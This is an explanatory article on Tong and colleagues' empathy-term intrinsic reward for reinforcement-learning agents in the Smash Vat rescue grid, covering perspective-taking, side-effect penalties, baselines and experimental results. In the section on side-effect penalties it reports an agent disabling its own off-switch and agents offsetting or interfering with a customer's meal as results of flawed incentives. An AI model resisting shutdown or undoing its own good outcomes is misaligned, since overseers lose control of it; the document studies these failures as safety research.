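# Perspective-taking as a source of altruistic motivation in reinforcement-learning agents

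## The idea and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numbers (rewards) that depend on what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. The designer chooses the rewards, and training gives the agent no incentive to take account of anything they leave out.

Suppose an agent's task is to reach a certain square on a grid, and someone is stuck a few squares off the shortest route. The agent may well register where the person is, but it will walk past because its reward doesn't depend on what happens to them and a detour would only delay it. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built a situation of this kind, modelled on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child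 who has fallen in. Their environment gives the agent a reward of 1.00 for reaching its goal, subtracts 0.01 for every step, and gives no reward for a rescue.

Tong and colleagues propose that an agent value another's position as if it were there itself, and reward itself when its own action improves that position. An agent that blunders into a vat stays there until the end of the episode, so it can learn from experience that a vat is a bad place to be. If it uses what it learned to estimate how good the position of someone else in a vat is, the estimate is low, and freeing them counts as an improvement. The designer has to specify that improving another's position is rewarded, but doesn't have to add a separate reward for rescues. This makes the approach more general than a list of rewarded acts, which would cover only rescues and whatever else the designer remembered to include.

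### Rewards, returns and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (on a grid, where everything is) and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its aim, in the standard formulation of the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, is to maximize its discounted reward. "Discounted" means that a reward counts for less the later it comes. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and every further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The sum is called the discounted return:

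return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With the rescue grid's rewards and γ = 0.9 (a round figure for the arithmetic, not a setting from the paper), an agent on the direct route takes two ordinary steps at −0.01 each and reaches the goal on the third for 1.00. Its return is −0.01 − 0.009 + 0.81 = 0.791. On a detour, the agent frees the trapped person with its third action and reaches the goal with its fifth. It receives the step penalty four times and the later goal reward is discounted to 0.656, so its return is 0.622. The rescue lowers the agent's return by 0.169, so an agent that maximizes its return will not take the detour.

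A Q-value is the total discounted reward an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state, assuming that it then follows its usual rule for choosing actions. The agent learns these values from experience, and once it has good ones, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. The proposal depends on a second use of Q-values. Because they reflect what the agent has learned about how good or bad it is to be in a state, they are a natural way to estimate how good or bad it is for *someone else* to be there.

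Task rewards, the ones the environment gives for the assigned job, are often sparse: most steps earn little or nothing. An agent in that position gets almost no feedback until it stumbles on success. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. The usual formula, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

where the weight β sets how much the second part counts. Most intrinsic rewards are there to drive exploration, and pay the agent for reaching states that are new or surprising to it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea back to Harry Harlow's observation, in 1950, that monkeys will work at puzzles with no prize on offer.

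Tong and colleagues use intrinsic reward for a different purpose. A curiosity bonus is meant to help the agent find its task reward, whereas a bonus for improving another's position (their empathy term) can lead the agent away from that reward, as the detour does. The strength of this effect depends on the weight, β. Suppose the agent estimates that the rescue improves the other's position by 0.1, and collects this as intrinsic reward at the moment of rescue. With β at 1, the detour is worth 0.703, which is still less than the 0.791 for walking past, so the agent doesn't make the rescue. If β is raised to 3 and the agent's estimate of the other's welfare stays the same, the detour is worth 0.865 and the agent takes it.

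Researchers typically fix this weight in advance and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although its value can strongly affect learning. That remark is about exploration, where a bad setting mostly makes the agent learn its task poorly. When the weight applies to someone's welfare, a bad setting can leave the agent with no motivation to help, even if it accurately estimates how much trouble that person is in.

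### Theory of mind and simulation

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent sees, believes, wants or will do. Philosophers also call it mindreading, and it is mostly ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the shop. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there.

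How people do this is disputed. According to the theory-theory, they rely on tacit knowledge about how minds work. According to the rival simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986 and Alvin Goldman did much to make prominent, people understand others largely by using their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's situation. For example, a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move imagines herself on the other side of the board. She takes on the opponent's beliefs and goals as best she can, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need a general theory of how chess players think, because she can use her own decision-making instead.

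In this line of work, perspective-taking usually means that an agent uses its own learned estimates of how good a position is to rate another's position. This appeals to people who build agents because a trained agent already has these estimates, and if it can also apply them to others, nobody has to build a second model.

Simulation theorists disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Susan Hurley held that the essential thing is reuse, in which the mechanism that serves a person's own seeing or deciding also works on someone else's behalf. Goldman objected that reuse isn't enough. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana while somebody else uses his visual machinery to picture the Golden Gate Bridge. He has reused the right mechanism, but what he pictures is nothing like what Lisa sees. The agents described here satisfy Hurley's condition by construction, since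 a single function rates both their own square and the other's. But reuse does not guarantee that the resulting number resembles anything about the other's actual situation.

Perspective-taking typically goes wrong through projection error, which is assigning one's own goals or values to another agent whose goals or values differ. The chess player avoids this by swapping in her opponent's goals before she starts. An agent heading for the north exit makes the error if it swaps in only its neighbour's position, because it then rates the neighbour's square by the distance to the north exit, even if the neighbour is heading south. To reduce this risk, Tong and colleagues rate the other's position with estimates that the agent has learned from randomly generated rewards instead of from its own task.

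Their "Theory of Mind" is also narrower than the psychologists' concept. Their agent observes the whole grid, including every other agent on it. Its calculation estimates how good a position is and contains no variable for what the other agent believes or intends. That may be enough for a rescue, but it would not be enough for the example of Steve and his bananas.

### Three things called empathy

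The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and it now covers several capacities that need not go together. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, distinguish three of them. Cognitive empathy is inferring another's mental state. Affective empathy is resonating with another's emotion. Empathic concern is the motivational part, the desire to promote the other's well-being. A nurse may infer from a chart that a patient is in pain, wince at it, and act to help, and any one of these can happen without the other two.

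Inference can occur without concern. A chess player takes her opponent's perspective in order to beat her, and simulation theorists who speak of empathy here are careful to say that the word implies no benevolence. Feeling can also occur without concern. A newborn who cries because another baby is crying has caught an emotion without being able to tell whose it is. In adults, a shared feeling can become so strong that it turns into what psychologists call personal distress, where another's suffering makes me feel bad, but not *for* them. Concern may not require shared feeling at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough to produce sympathy, and whether shared feeling leads to sympathy is a contingent question that calls for empirical research.

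The parts are easier to tell apart in artificial agents, because each has its own place in a formula. The agent's estimate of the other's position serves as a modest form of cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is missing. Albarracin and colleagues state that they do not model it, and the method of Tong and colleagues has no component for it either. The designer introduces concern by adding the estimate to the agent's own objective with a weight, which may be called the other-regarding weight. If the weight is zero, the agent still has the estimate, but it has no effect. If the weight is negative, the agent gains from the other's losses, which Albarracin and colleagues call spite, and an accurate estimate is as useful to it as to a kind agent.

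This is a reason to be careful with one claim in the rescue paper. Tong and colleagues call theory of mind a prerequisite for altruistic motivation, which is plausible for their agent, since it could hardly reward itself for improving a position it had no way to rate. They also describe its mechanism as *generating* such motivation once people consider others' well-being when imagining the future. That doesn't follow from its being a prerequisite, and in their formula the motivation comes from a plus sign and a weight that the researchers chose. Albarracin and colleagues separate whether an agent models what its partner will do from whether the partner's outcomes count in the agent's own objective, and their experiments vary one without the other.

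### Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motive

"Altruism" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the usual sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, behaviour is altruistic when its motive is a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. In a broader sense, the word covers any behaviour that benefits others, whatever the motive, such as a mother bear defending her cubs. Social scientists often use a version of the broad sense. Clavien and Chapuisat's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, requires a benefit to others, some cost to the agent, and no foreseeable way for the agent to get compensation, without reference to the agent's psychology.

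The motive is much harder to establish, even in people. Philosophers distinguish ultimate desires, which a person has for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which serve some further desire. Someone who helps a stranger may ultimately want the stranger to be better off, or she may want to relieve her own distress at seeing the stranger or to avoid being thought callous. The help looks the same in each case. Psychologists have spent decades designing experiments to tell these motives apart, and the debate continues.

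Experiments on artificial agents measure behaviour, such as how often the agent frees the trapped person and how much task reward it gives up to do so. The sacrifice has to be measured in task reward because the detour in the example above increases the agent's *total* reward when β is 3. An agent with no term for others in its reward may free someone only because the vat is in its way, so a rescue that requires a detour is far better evidence of altruistic motivation than one on the shortest path.

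Because experimenters wrote the agent's reward, they can delete the empathy term, retrain the agent, and see whether it stops helping. If it does, they know which part of the design produced the helping. Psychologists can't run this test on human volunteers. The result still doesn't show that the agent helps for the other's sake. One could argue that it plainly doesn't, since everything it does serves to raise its own reward. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) take a milder view of the human counterpart. They hold that a desire for another's well-being that someone acquired because it was rewarding has a selfish origin, but can still count as altruistic, in what they call a non-classical sense, because of what it is a desire *for*. Counting rescues can't settle whether a trained network has desires of any kind.

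Evidence can still tell us whether the agent estimates the other's welfare correctly and what makes it act on that estimate. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. An agent with an accurate estimate won't help if it gives the other's welfare zero weight. If it gives that welfare a large weight but estimates it wrongly, it can go out of its way to rescue someone who was happy where they were.

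## How the agent values its own and another's imagined state

The agent that Tong and colleagues built chooses its actions using a neural network, which learns which action brings the most total reward. It rates positions separately, using 30 other sets of Q-values. At every step, it uses these ratings to work out whether its action narrowed its own prospects and whether it changed someone else's. Both results go into the reward that trains the network.

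### Thirty imaginary goals

Each of the 30 sets belongs to one imaginary reward function. Before training, the program assigns each function a random reward for every state and action, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One function may give 0.93 for standing still in the top left corner and 0.08 for stepping away from it, while another gives 0.15 and 0.70. These rewards are unrelated to the goal square and stay the same throughout training.

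For each imaginary function R_i the agent learns Q_i, an estimate of the discounted return it could collect if R_i were its real reward and it played as well as possible. Tong and colleagues call this self-imagination, although the agent doesn't run 30 simulated worlds. It walks around the real grid, and after each real step it looks up what every one of the 30 functions would have paid for that step. Then it updates all 30 estimates with the same rule:

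Q_i(s, a) ← max[ Q_i(s, a), R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took and s′ is the state it reached. The inner maximum runs over the actions a′ that it could take next. The second entry in the brackets is the imaginary reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the agent currently estimates it. This sum replaces the stored estimate only if it is larger.

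Suppose the agent walks into a vat, where it will stay until the episode ends, and one of the functions gives a reward of 0.5 for every step there. If the estimate starts at zero, the first update raises it to 0.5, the second to 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.995, and the third to 1.485. It keeps rising towards 50 and reaches about 32 after 100 steps in the vat. The estimate therefore depends on how much time the agent has spent in vats as well as on the value of being in one.

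Ordinary Q-learning, which earlier work used for this purpose, moves the stored estimate a fraction of the way towards each new result, so an action whose results vary ends up with roughly their average. The rule of Tong and colleagues keeps the best result instead. This is safe if the same action in the same state always has the same result, as in the rescue grid, where the other person never moves and nothing else changes unless the agent acts. If every estimate starts at or below its true value, no update can push it above that value, because each update adds a reward the agent is certain to get to an estimate of later rewards that is not too high. The estimates can only rise, and with enough experience they reach their true values.

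Where outcomes are random, the same rule makes the agent too optimistic. Suppose one attempt in ten to cross a ditch on a plank succeeds and puts the agent in a position worth 95, while the other nine end in a position worth 50. Trying the plank is then worth 54.5 on average. Under the maximum rule, a single success fixes the estimate near 95, and later falls never lower it. The agent would also misjudge other people, rating someone at the near end of the plank as almost as well off as someone already across, so it would see little reason to help them over. Similarly, if a passer-by once freed the agent from a vat during training, its estimate for sitting in a vat would jump and stay high, and from then on it would underestimate how badly off a trapped person is.

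### What the ratings measure

A simplified grid shows how large these numbers can get. Suppose the imaginary reward depends only on the square where the agent stands, γ is 0.99 as in the experiments, and the agent has fully learned its Q-values. A reward r that arrives at every step forever has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ) = 100r.

A trapped agent receives only the reward of its own square. That reward averages 0.5 over many random reward functions, so being trapped is worth about 0.5/0.01 = 50. An agent that can walk among 20 squares goes to the one with the highest reward. The largest of 20 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 20/21, or about 0.95, so settling there is worth about 95. A three-step walk reduces this by one or two points, because each step earns perhaps 0.5 instead of 0.95. Release from the vat is therefore worth about 45, while reaching the goal square gives a reward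 of 1.

The gap is narrower under Tong and colleagues' definition. Their imaginary functions assign a separate reward to each of the six actions (four moves, smashing and doing nothing), and a trapped agent can still choose which useless action to repeat. The largest of six random numbers averages 6/7, which makes being trapped worth about 86 and release only about 10, still ten times the reward for the goal.

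Averaging over many functions makes the estimated values more reliable. In the simplified grid, a single function that happens to assign a reward of 0.9 to the vat's square would make release seem worth only about 5. The estimated value of being trapped typically differs from the average of 50 by about 29 points with one function, and by about 5 when averaged over 30.

When the agent values states using random goals, the result measures freedom to act. Averaged over all possible reward functions, every square gives the same reward, so the agent can't learn that one place is pleasant and another painful. A position scores well only if many others are within easy reach of it. This suits Sima Guang's vat, because a child in a vat can't go anywhere, but the agent's estimate would be the same if the vat were dry and comfortable. Drowning affects the estimate only insofar as it resembles confinement.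 Someone who is ill but can walk about would get a high rating, while a toddler in a playpen would get a low one, as would a man who has locked himself in his study to work. The agent would estimate a large benefit from letting either of them out.

This changes the risk of projection error without removing it. The agent now assumes that other people would welcome more options, whatever their goal is, rather than that they want to reach the agent's own goal. This assumption is sensible for a stranger but poor for someone who is already where they want to be.

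### Where the idea comes from

The use of random rewards comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because it wasn't told to avoid it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. "Attainable utility" means how well the agent could do at a given goal from its current state, which a Q-value measures.

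Their argument is that serious damage gets in the way of many goals at once. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken vase with every objective that involves vases. An agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, even if nobody knows what that is. To apply this, the agent computes a penalty for each action:

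penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. It then divides the penalty by the sum of all the Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ (lambda), and subtracts it from the task reward.

Turner and colleagues used 30 random functions by default, as Tong and colleagues did, and found that as few as five were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later needed only one in larger environments (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). A single function may be enough to discourage damage in general, but for the reason given above, it would be a risky way to estimate how badly off a particular person is.

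Random reward functions can discourage an agent from smashing a vat, even though none of them is about vats, because they depend on the whole state of the grid, including whether the vat is intact. In a simplified version, an agent that can stand on 20 squares with the vat either intact or smashed has 40 situations to choose from. It can move to the best of these and stay there, which gives an average reward of 40/41 and a total value of about 97.6. Once it has smashed the vat, only 20 situations are left, and the best of those has a value of about 95.2. Smashing the vat therefore lowers the value the agent can reach by about 2.3 on average. For half of the functions, the best situation is one with the vat smashed, so the agent loses nothing. For the other half, the loss is permanent. With a harmless and reversible action, such as a step to the left, the agent loses only the time it takes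 to step back.

A related method gives the agent a bonus for what it could still do later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat the present task as the first of two in the same environment, where the agent doesn't know what the second will be. If the agent breaks a vase during the first task, it can't put flowers in that vase during the second. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state. The task contributes γⁿ to the bonus if the agent would need n steps to get there, and nothing if it can no longer get there. The agent averages these contributions over all possible target states.

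Both methods concern the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the value functions in the future-task method depend on which actions the agent can perform. Tong and colleagues keep the random goals and the comparison with doing nothing, but their agent also applies its Q-values to someone else's position. This has the same limitation, because the Q-values estimate how free the agent would be in the other's place with its own ability to move and smash vats. If the other person can't break vats, being surrounded by them is worse for that person than the agent estimates.

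### What to compare an action with

To determine whether an action did good or harm, the agent needs a baseline state of the world to compare with, not just a Q-value. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines three candidate baselines and shows how two of them create bad incentives.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. This works when the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise an agent penalized for every difference from the starting state has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

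The agent could instead compare the present with how things would be if it had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent now leaves the dish alone. But this baseline fails in a second environment, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after saving it, the agent receives a penalty at every later step for the difference between the intact vase and the broken one. It therefore collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

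Tong and colleagues use as their baseline the state that would follow if the agent did nothing on this one step. Each action then counts once, when the agent takes it, and doing nothing never carries a penalty. Turner and colleagues had compared this baseline with two alternatives, the starting state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, on otherwise identical agents. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person, and the one with the never-acted baseline returned a rescued vase to the belt. The agent with the one-step baseline did neither.

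In the rescue grid the first two baselines are the same, because nothing there changes unless the agent acts. With either one, the agent would receive the penalty for a smashed vat again on every later step. If the empathy term used the same baseline, the agent would also receive the benefit of a rescue again on every later step, giving it a reason to delay reaching the goal and ending the episode. Comparing one step at a time avoids both problems.

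The step-by-step baseline can miss harm that arrives late. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of what happens if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalised no more for leaving the door open than for closing it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that runs from the beginning of the episode. Flo, who summarised a post on the problem for the Alignment Newsletter, describes it as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The post describes a car that has accelerated towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. By then, doing nothing means driving on, so an agent with the step-by-step baseline receives no penalty for hitting the pedestrian.

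An empathy term would change this last case. If the agent also values the pedestrian's position and compares braking with doing nothing, it earns a reward for braking because that leaves the pedestrian much better off. But the earlier acceleration may have brought almost no penalty, since the pedestrian could still have stepped aside at that point, and Q-values are calculated as if whoever is in a position will act optimally from then on. The agent could therefore earn a reward for removing a danger that it was barely penalized for creating. The rescue grid contains no delayed dangers, so the experiments don't test this.

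Krakovna and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default, which can be bad, rather than how things ought to be. Its purpose is to separate the agent's effects from everything else. In the rescue grid, the child stays in the vat by default, so leaving the child there counts as no effect. An agent that compares its own prospects with that default therefore has no reason to intervene.

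### From ratings to rewards

The side-effect penalty of Tong and colleagues covers the agent's own prospects. For each of the 30 imaginary functions, the agent compares the Q-value of its action with the Q-value of doing nothing. It sets gains to zero, takes the size of each loss, and averages:

R_nse = (1/N) × sum over i of |min(0, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅))|

The subscript stands for "negative side effects". The method of Turner and colleagues also penalises gains. Although nobody minds if an agent becomes more capable of doing what its designers want, an agent can also gain by preventing its own shutdown. If its operators are about to switch it off and it disables the switch, its prospects under nearly every imaginary goal improve compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. When Turner and colleagues tested a version that penalised only losses, the agent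 disabled its off-switch, while the version that penalised changes in both directions left the switch alone.

The second version succeeded only because it looked several steps ahead. If an agent can still disable the switch on its next move, it loses just one step of imaginary reward by doing nothing now. In Turner and colleagues' example, the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with an actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ. Tong and colleagues count only losses and compare a single step. This does no harm in a grid without an off-switch, but the penalty wouldn't keep an agent from resisting correction elsewhere. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the choice between penalising all changes and penalising only losses altered the result only in the vase environment, when combined with the never-acted baseline.

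The empathy term uses the same 30 sets of Q-values. The agent replaces its own state with the other's, which Tong and colleagues write as s^others, and averages the differences:

R_emp = (1/N) × sum over i of (Q_i(s^others, a) − Q_i(s^others, ∅))

Here, an action that gives the other person more freedom earns a reward, and one that takes freedom away incurs a penalty. If the term works as its designers intend, breaking open an occupied vat in the simplified grid earns a reward of about 45, and pushing someone into a vat incurs a penalty of the same size.

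Keeping the signs also makes the agent more cautious about its own options than about other people's. Suppose an action improves a position by 2 points under 15 of the imaginary goals and worsens it by 2 points under the other 15. If the position is the agent's own, the side-effect penalty is 1, because gains count as zero in the average over all 30 goals. If the position is someone else's, the empathy term is zero, because the gains cancel the losses. A person who cared about one of the 15 goals with losses would be worse off, but the agent has no information about which goals the person cares about.

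### A gap in the printed formula

The empathy formula is hard to take literally. Q_i(s, a) is the value of being in state s and taking action a *oneself*. When the agent substitutes the other's state, the formula gives the value of being in the other's position and taking the rescuer's action there. But the rescuer does the smashing from outside the vat, and what matters to the person inside is what happens to the vat.

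An agent in a vat stays trapped whatever it does, so its value for either "smash" or "do nothing" is the imaginary reward for that action plus the discounted value of still being in the vat. When the agent subtracts one value from the other, the discounted term cancels, leaving the difference between two random rewards, which averages zero. On this reading, the agent would get no systematic reward for a rescue. Averaged over 30 functions, the empathy term would typically be within a tenth of a point of zero and as likely to be negative as positive.

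Tong and colleagues clearly mean something else, because they describe the term as the effect on others of a change in the environment caused by the agent's action. One calculation that fits this description is to let the agent act, take the best Q-value of the other's resulting state, and subtract the best Q-value of the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Their algorithm listing somewhat supports this reading, because the agent records the other's *next* state after each action, although the printed formula doesn't use it. The future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues has the same structure, since it depends on the value of the state the agent has reached.

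On that reading, the term is about 45 for a rescue in the simplified grid. Tong and colleagues write that their code is available as the "SmashVat" example in BrainCog, a software platform for brain-inspired AI. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check in the code which calculation the agents ran, because the agent has a reason to help under only one of the two readings.

### The total reward

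The agent adds everything up as follows:

R_total = (R_env − α R_nse + β R_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

R_env is the task reward from the environment, α is the weight on the side-effect penalty, and β is the other-regarding weight. Dividing by the average of the two weights keeps the total from growing when the weights do. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, since dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

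In most of their tests Tong and colleagues set α equal to β. The formula then reduces to

R_total = R_env/α − R_nse + R_emp

so raising both weights together only shrinks the task reward. At α = β = 1 the goal is worth 1.00. At α = β = 20 it is worth 0.05, while a rescue and a smashed vat count for exactly what they did before. Tests that vary the two weights together therefore show how the agent trades its task against the other two considerations. They can't show how it trades damage against rescue, because that exchange rate is β/α, which stays at 1. If α were 10 and β were 5, each point of the agent's own lost options would cancel two points of somebody else's gain.

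The discount factor also acts as a weight on the intrinsic terms, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, which turns it into a proportion. Tong and colleagues omit this division, so the size of both intrinsic terms depends on the discount factor. In the simplified grid, release is worth about 45 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives 5 for the trapped agent and about 9.5 for the free one, so release is worth about 4.5, and somewhat less after the walk. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 for an unrelated reason, perhaps to speed up training, would therefore reduce the value the agent places on helping another by a factor of about ten.

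Because of this scale, a very small β can be enough. In the earlier example, the detour of two extra steps lowers the task return by about 0.04 at γ = 0.99. The rescue comes on the third action, so it is discounted by two steps and adds about 44 times β. Without the side-effect penalty, the agent makes the detour once β exceeds roughly one-thousandth. The penalty for breaking the vat doesn't change this threshold much when α and β are equal, because it is about 2.3 in the simplified grid, compared with 45 for the rescue. Rescue takes priority over property in this example because confinement removes nearly all of a person's options, while a broken vat removes a few of the agent's.

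These figures illustrate the mechanism but probably overstate what the trained agents computed. Tong and colleagues report that at α = β = 1 the penalty could be too weak to stop an agent from smashing an empty vat for a shortcut. Such a shortcut gains only a few hundredths of a point, so a penalty of 2.3 would easily have outweighed it.

The missing division also raises a question about the end of an episode. In the grids of Turner and colleagues, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. After that it can earn nothing under any imaginary function, so all the auxiliary Q-values are zero. The penalty for finishing is then everything the agent could otherwise have earned, and dividing by that same amount makes it exactly λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Without the division, the penalty for finishing in the simplified grid would be about 95, against a goal reward of 1.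 The agents of Tong and colleagues do reach their goal, so their program evidently handles the last step differently, though the printed equations contain no separate rule for it.

Designers still choose the weights by judgement in this whole family of methods, and the method of Tong and colleagues has two to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original attainable utility preservation: the agent has to compute all the auxiliary Q-functions, designers have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and the method offers no guarantee about how often the agent will violate the safety requirement.

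### What the method needs

To compare a person's position with and without its own intervention, the agent has to know where that person is and what is around them. The agent observes the whole rescue grid as three layers, each 7 by 5 squares. The first shows the walls, vats and goal, the second marks the agent's own square, and the third marks the squares of others. An agent that saw only its immediate surroundings would have to infer the other's state.

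The layers also make it easy for the agent to take another's perspective. To describe the world from the position of the person in the vat, the agent can mark that person's square in the second layer instead of its own and leave the map as it is. This works because the description is a view from above with a marker for "me". A robot's camera image has no such marker, so to see a room from where somebody else is standing, the robot would have to construct an image it has never received. Any mistake in that image would carry over into its estimate of how the person is doing.

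The agent also needs to have been in the bad state itself, so Tong and colleagues let the vats trap it too. Early training ensures that this happens, because the agent acts entirely at random for the first 500 of 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions then falls gradually to 1%. An agent that had learned to avoid vats before ever entering one would have no experience to base its estimate on.

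The agent's estimate for a state it has never experienced would be whatever number the program started with. If that number is zero, the agent rates every unfamiliar state as terrible, including the pleasant ones, and may go out of its way to move someone from a place only because it is unfamiliar. If the starting number is high, the agent rates unfamiliar dangers as harmless, and the maximum rule would preserve that rating even after the agent had experienced them. This is a serious restriction outside a simulated grid, because a robot can't learn first-hand what it is like to be a person trapped in a burning house the way a simulated agent can learn about a vat by falling into it a few hundred times.

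Finally, the agent and the other person must have similar abilities. Tong and colleagues justify using one set of Q-values for both by arguing that the two share an environment and can expect similar results from interacting with it. This holds in their experiments, where the other person is represented by a stationary marker on the same grid.

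## The rescue experiments and what they show

Tong and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated world called Smash Vat, a 7 by 5 grid with walls, a goal and one or more vats. In some versions, a person is stuck in one of the vats. The task reward consists only of 1.00 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each step, so an agent that goes out of its way to free the person or spare a vat must do so because of its intrinsic rewards.

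Vats trap the agent too, and this is how it learns, early in training, what value to assign to being trapped. Once it has learned to stay out of them, an agent with a vat in its path can either smash it or walk around it. A single blow breaks every vat directly above, below, left and right of the agent, which matters in one of the layouts.

### Six layouts

In the simplest layout, an empty vat stands on the shortest route to the goal. The agent can save a few steps by breaking it, so its task conflicts with leaving the vat intact. In a second layout, a person is inside that vat. Breaking it now both shortens the route and rescues the person, and the only reason not to break it is concern for the vat itself.

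A third layout places the occupied vat to one side of the route, so the agent has to leave its path to free the person and gains nothing for its task by doing so. Two more layouts use a C-shaped arrangement with more than one vat. All the vats are empty in one layout, and one vat holds a person in the other.

In the last layout, which Tong and colleagues call "smash and detour", an agent that strikes the occupied vat from the left also breaks an empty one. If it walks further and strikes from above, it breaks only the vat with the person in it. An agent that cares about both people and property should take the longer route.

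Tong and colleagues ran the 10,000 episodes of training with six random seeds, so the program made different random choices each time. They averaged the results over the last 100 episodes. The agent still takes a random action on 1% of its steps in those episodes, which is probably why many success rates fall just short of 1.

The researchers compared their agent with two others. One was a plain deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns Q-values from the task reward alone. The other was Empathic DQN, an earlier method that rates another's position with the agent's own task values. They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the reward and training the agent again. The table gives the share of vats still intact at the end of an episode and the share of episodes in which the agent freed the person.

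| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | Task reward and side-effect penalty | Task reward and empathy term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the route | Vats intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Occupied vat on the route | Vats intact | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| | Rescues | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Occupied vat beside the route | Vats intact | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
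| | Rescues | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| C-shape, nobody trapped | Vats intact | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| C-shape, one person trapped | Vats intact | 0.502 | 0.733 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| | Rescues | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Smash and detour | Vats intact | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |
| | Rescues | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

### Why the agent rescues people

With the task reward alone, the agent freed the person in 98.7% of episodes when the vat stood on its route. But the same kind of agent also broke the vat about 96% of the time when it was empty, and when the occupied vat stood beside the route, the rescue rate was 0.0%. The agent was breaking vats to reach the goal sooner, so the high rescue rate isn't evidence of altruism.

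The C-shaped layout supports the same conclusion. Both agents did the same amount of damage, leaving half of the vats intact, but the agent with the full reward freed the person in 99.5% of episodes, while the agent with only the task reward did so in 0.3%. The task-reward agent must have broken an empty vat and walked past the occupied one.

The most informative comparison is between the full reward and the version that lacks only the empathy term. In the four layouts with a person, rescue rates were between 0.995 and 0.998 with the full reward and between 0.000 and 0.003 without the empathy term. Since nothing else in the reward changed, the empathy term makes these agents rescue people, including in the layouts where a rescue takes them off their route.

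The rescue rates also suggest how to fill the gap in the printed formula. Read literally, the formula gives an empathy reward that averages about zero, which could hardly have raised the rescue rate from 0.000 to 0.998. The program that produced the table therefore presumably evaluates the position that the agent's action leaves the person in.

An agent with the side-effect penalty but no empathy term is worse for the trapped person than one that pursues only its task. In the layout with the occupied vat on the route, adding the penalty reduced the rescue rate from 0.987 to 0.003, because the agent had learned to walk round vats and avoided the occupied one too. Tong and colleagues similarly argue that methods which only avoid side effects leave an agent too conservative to help.

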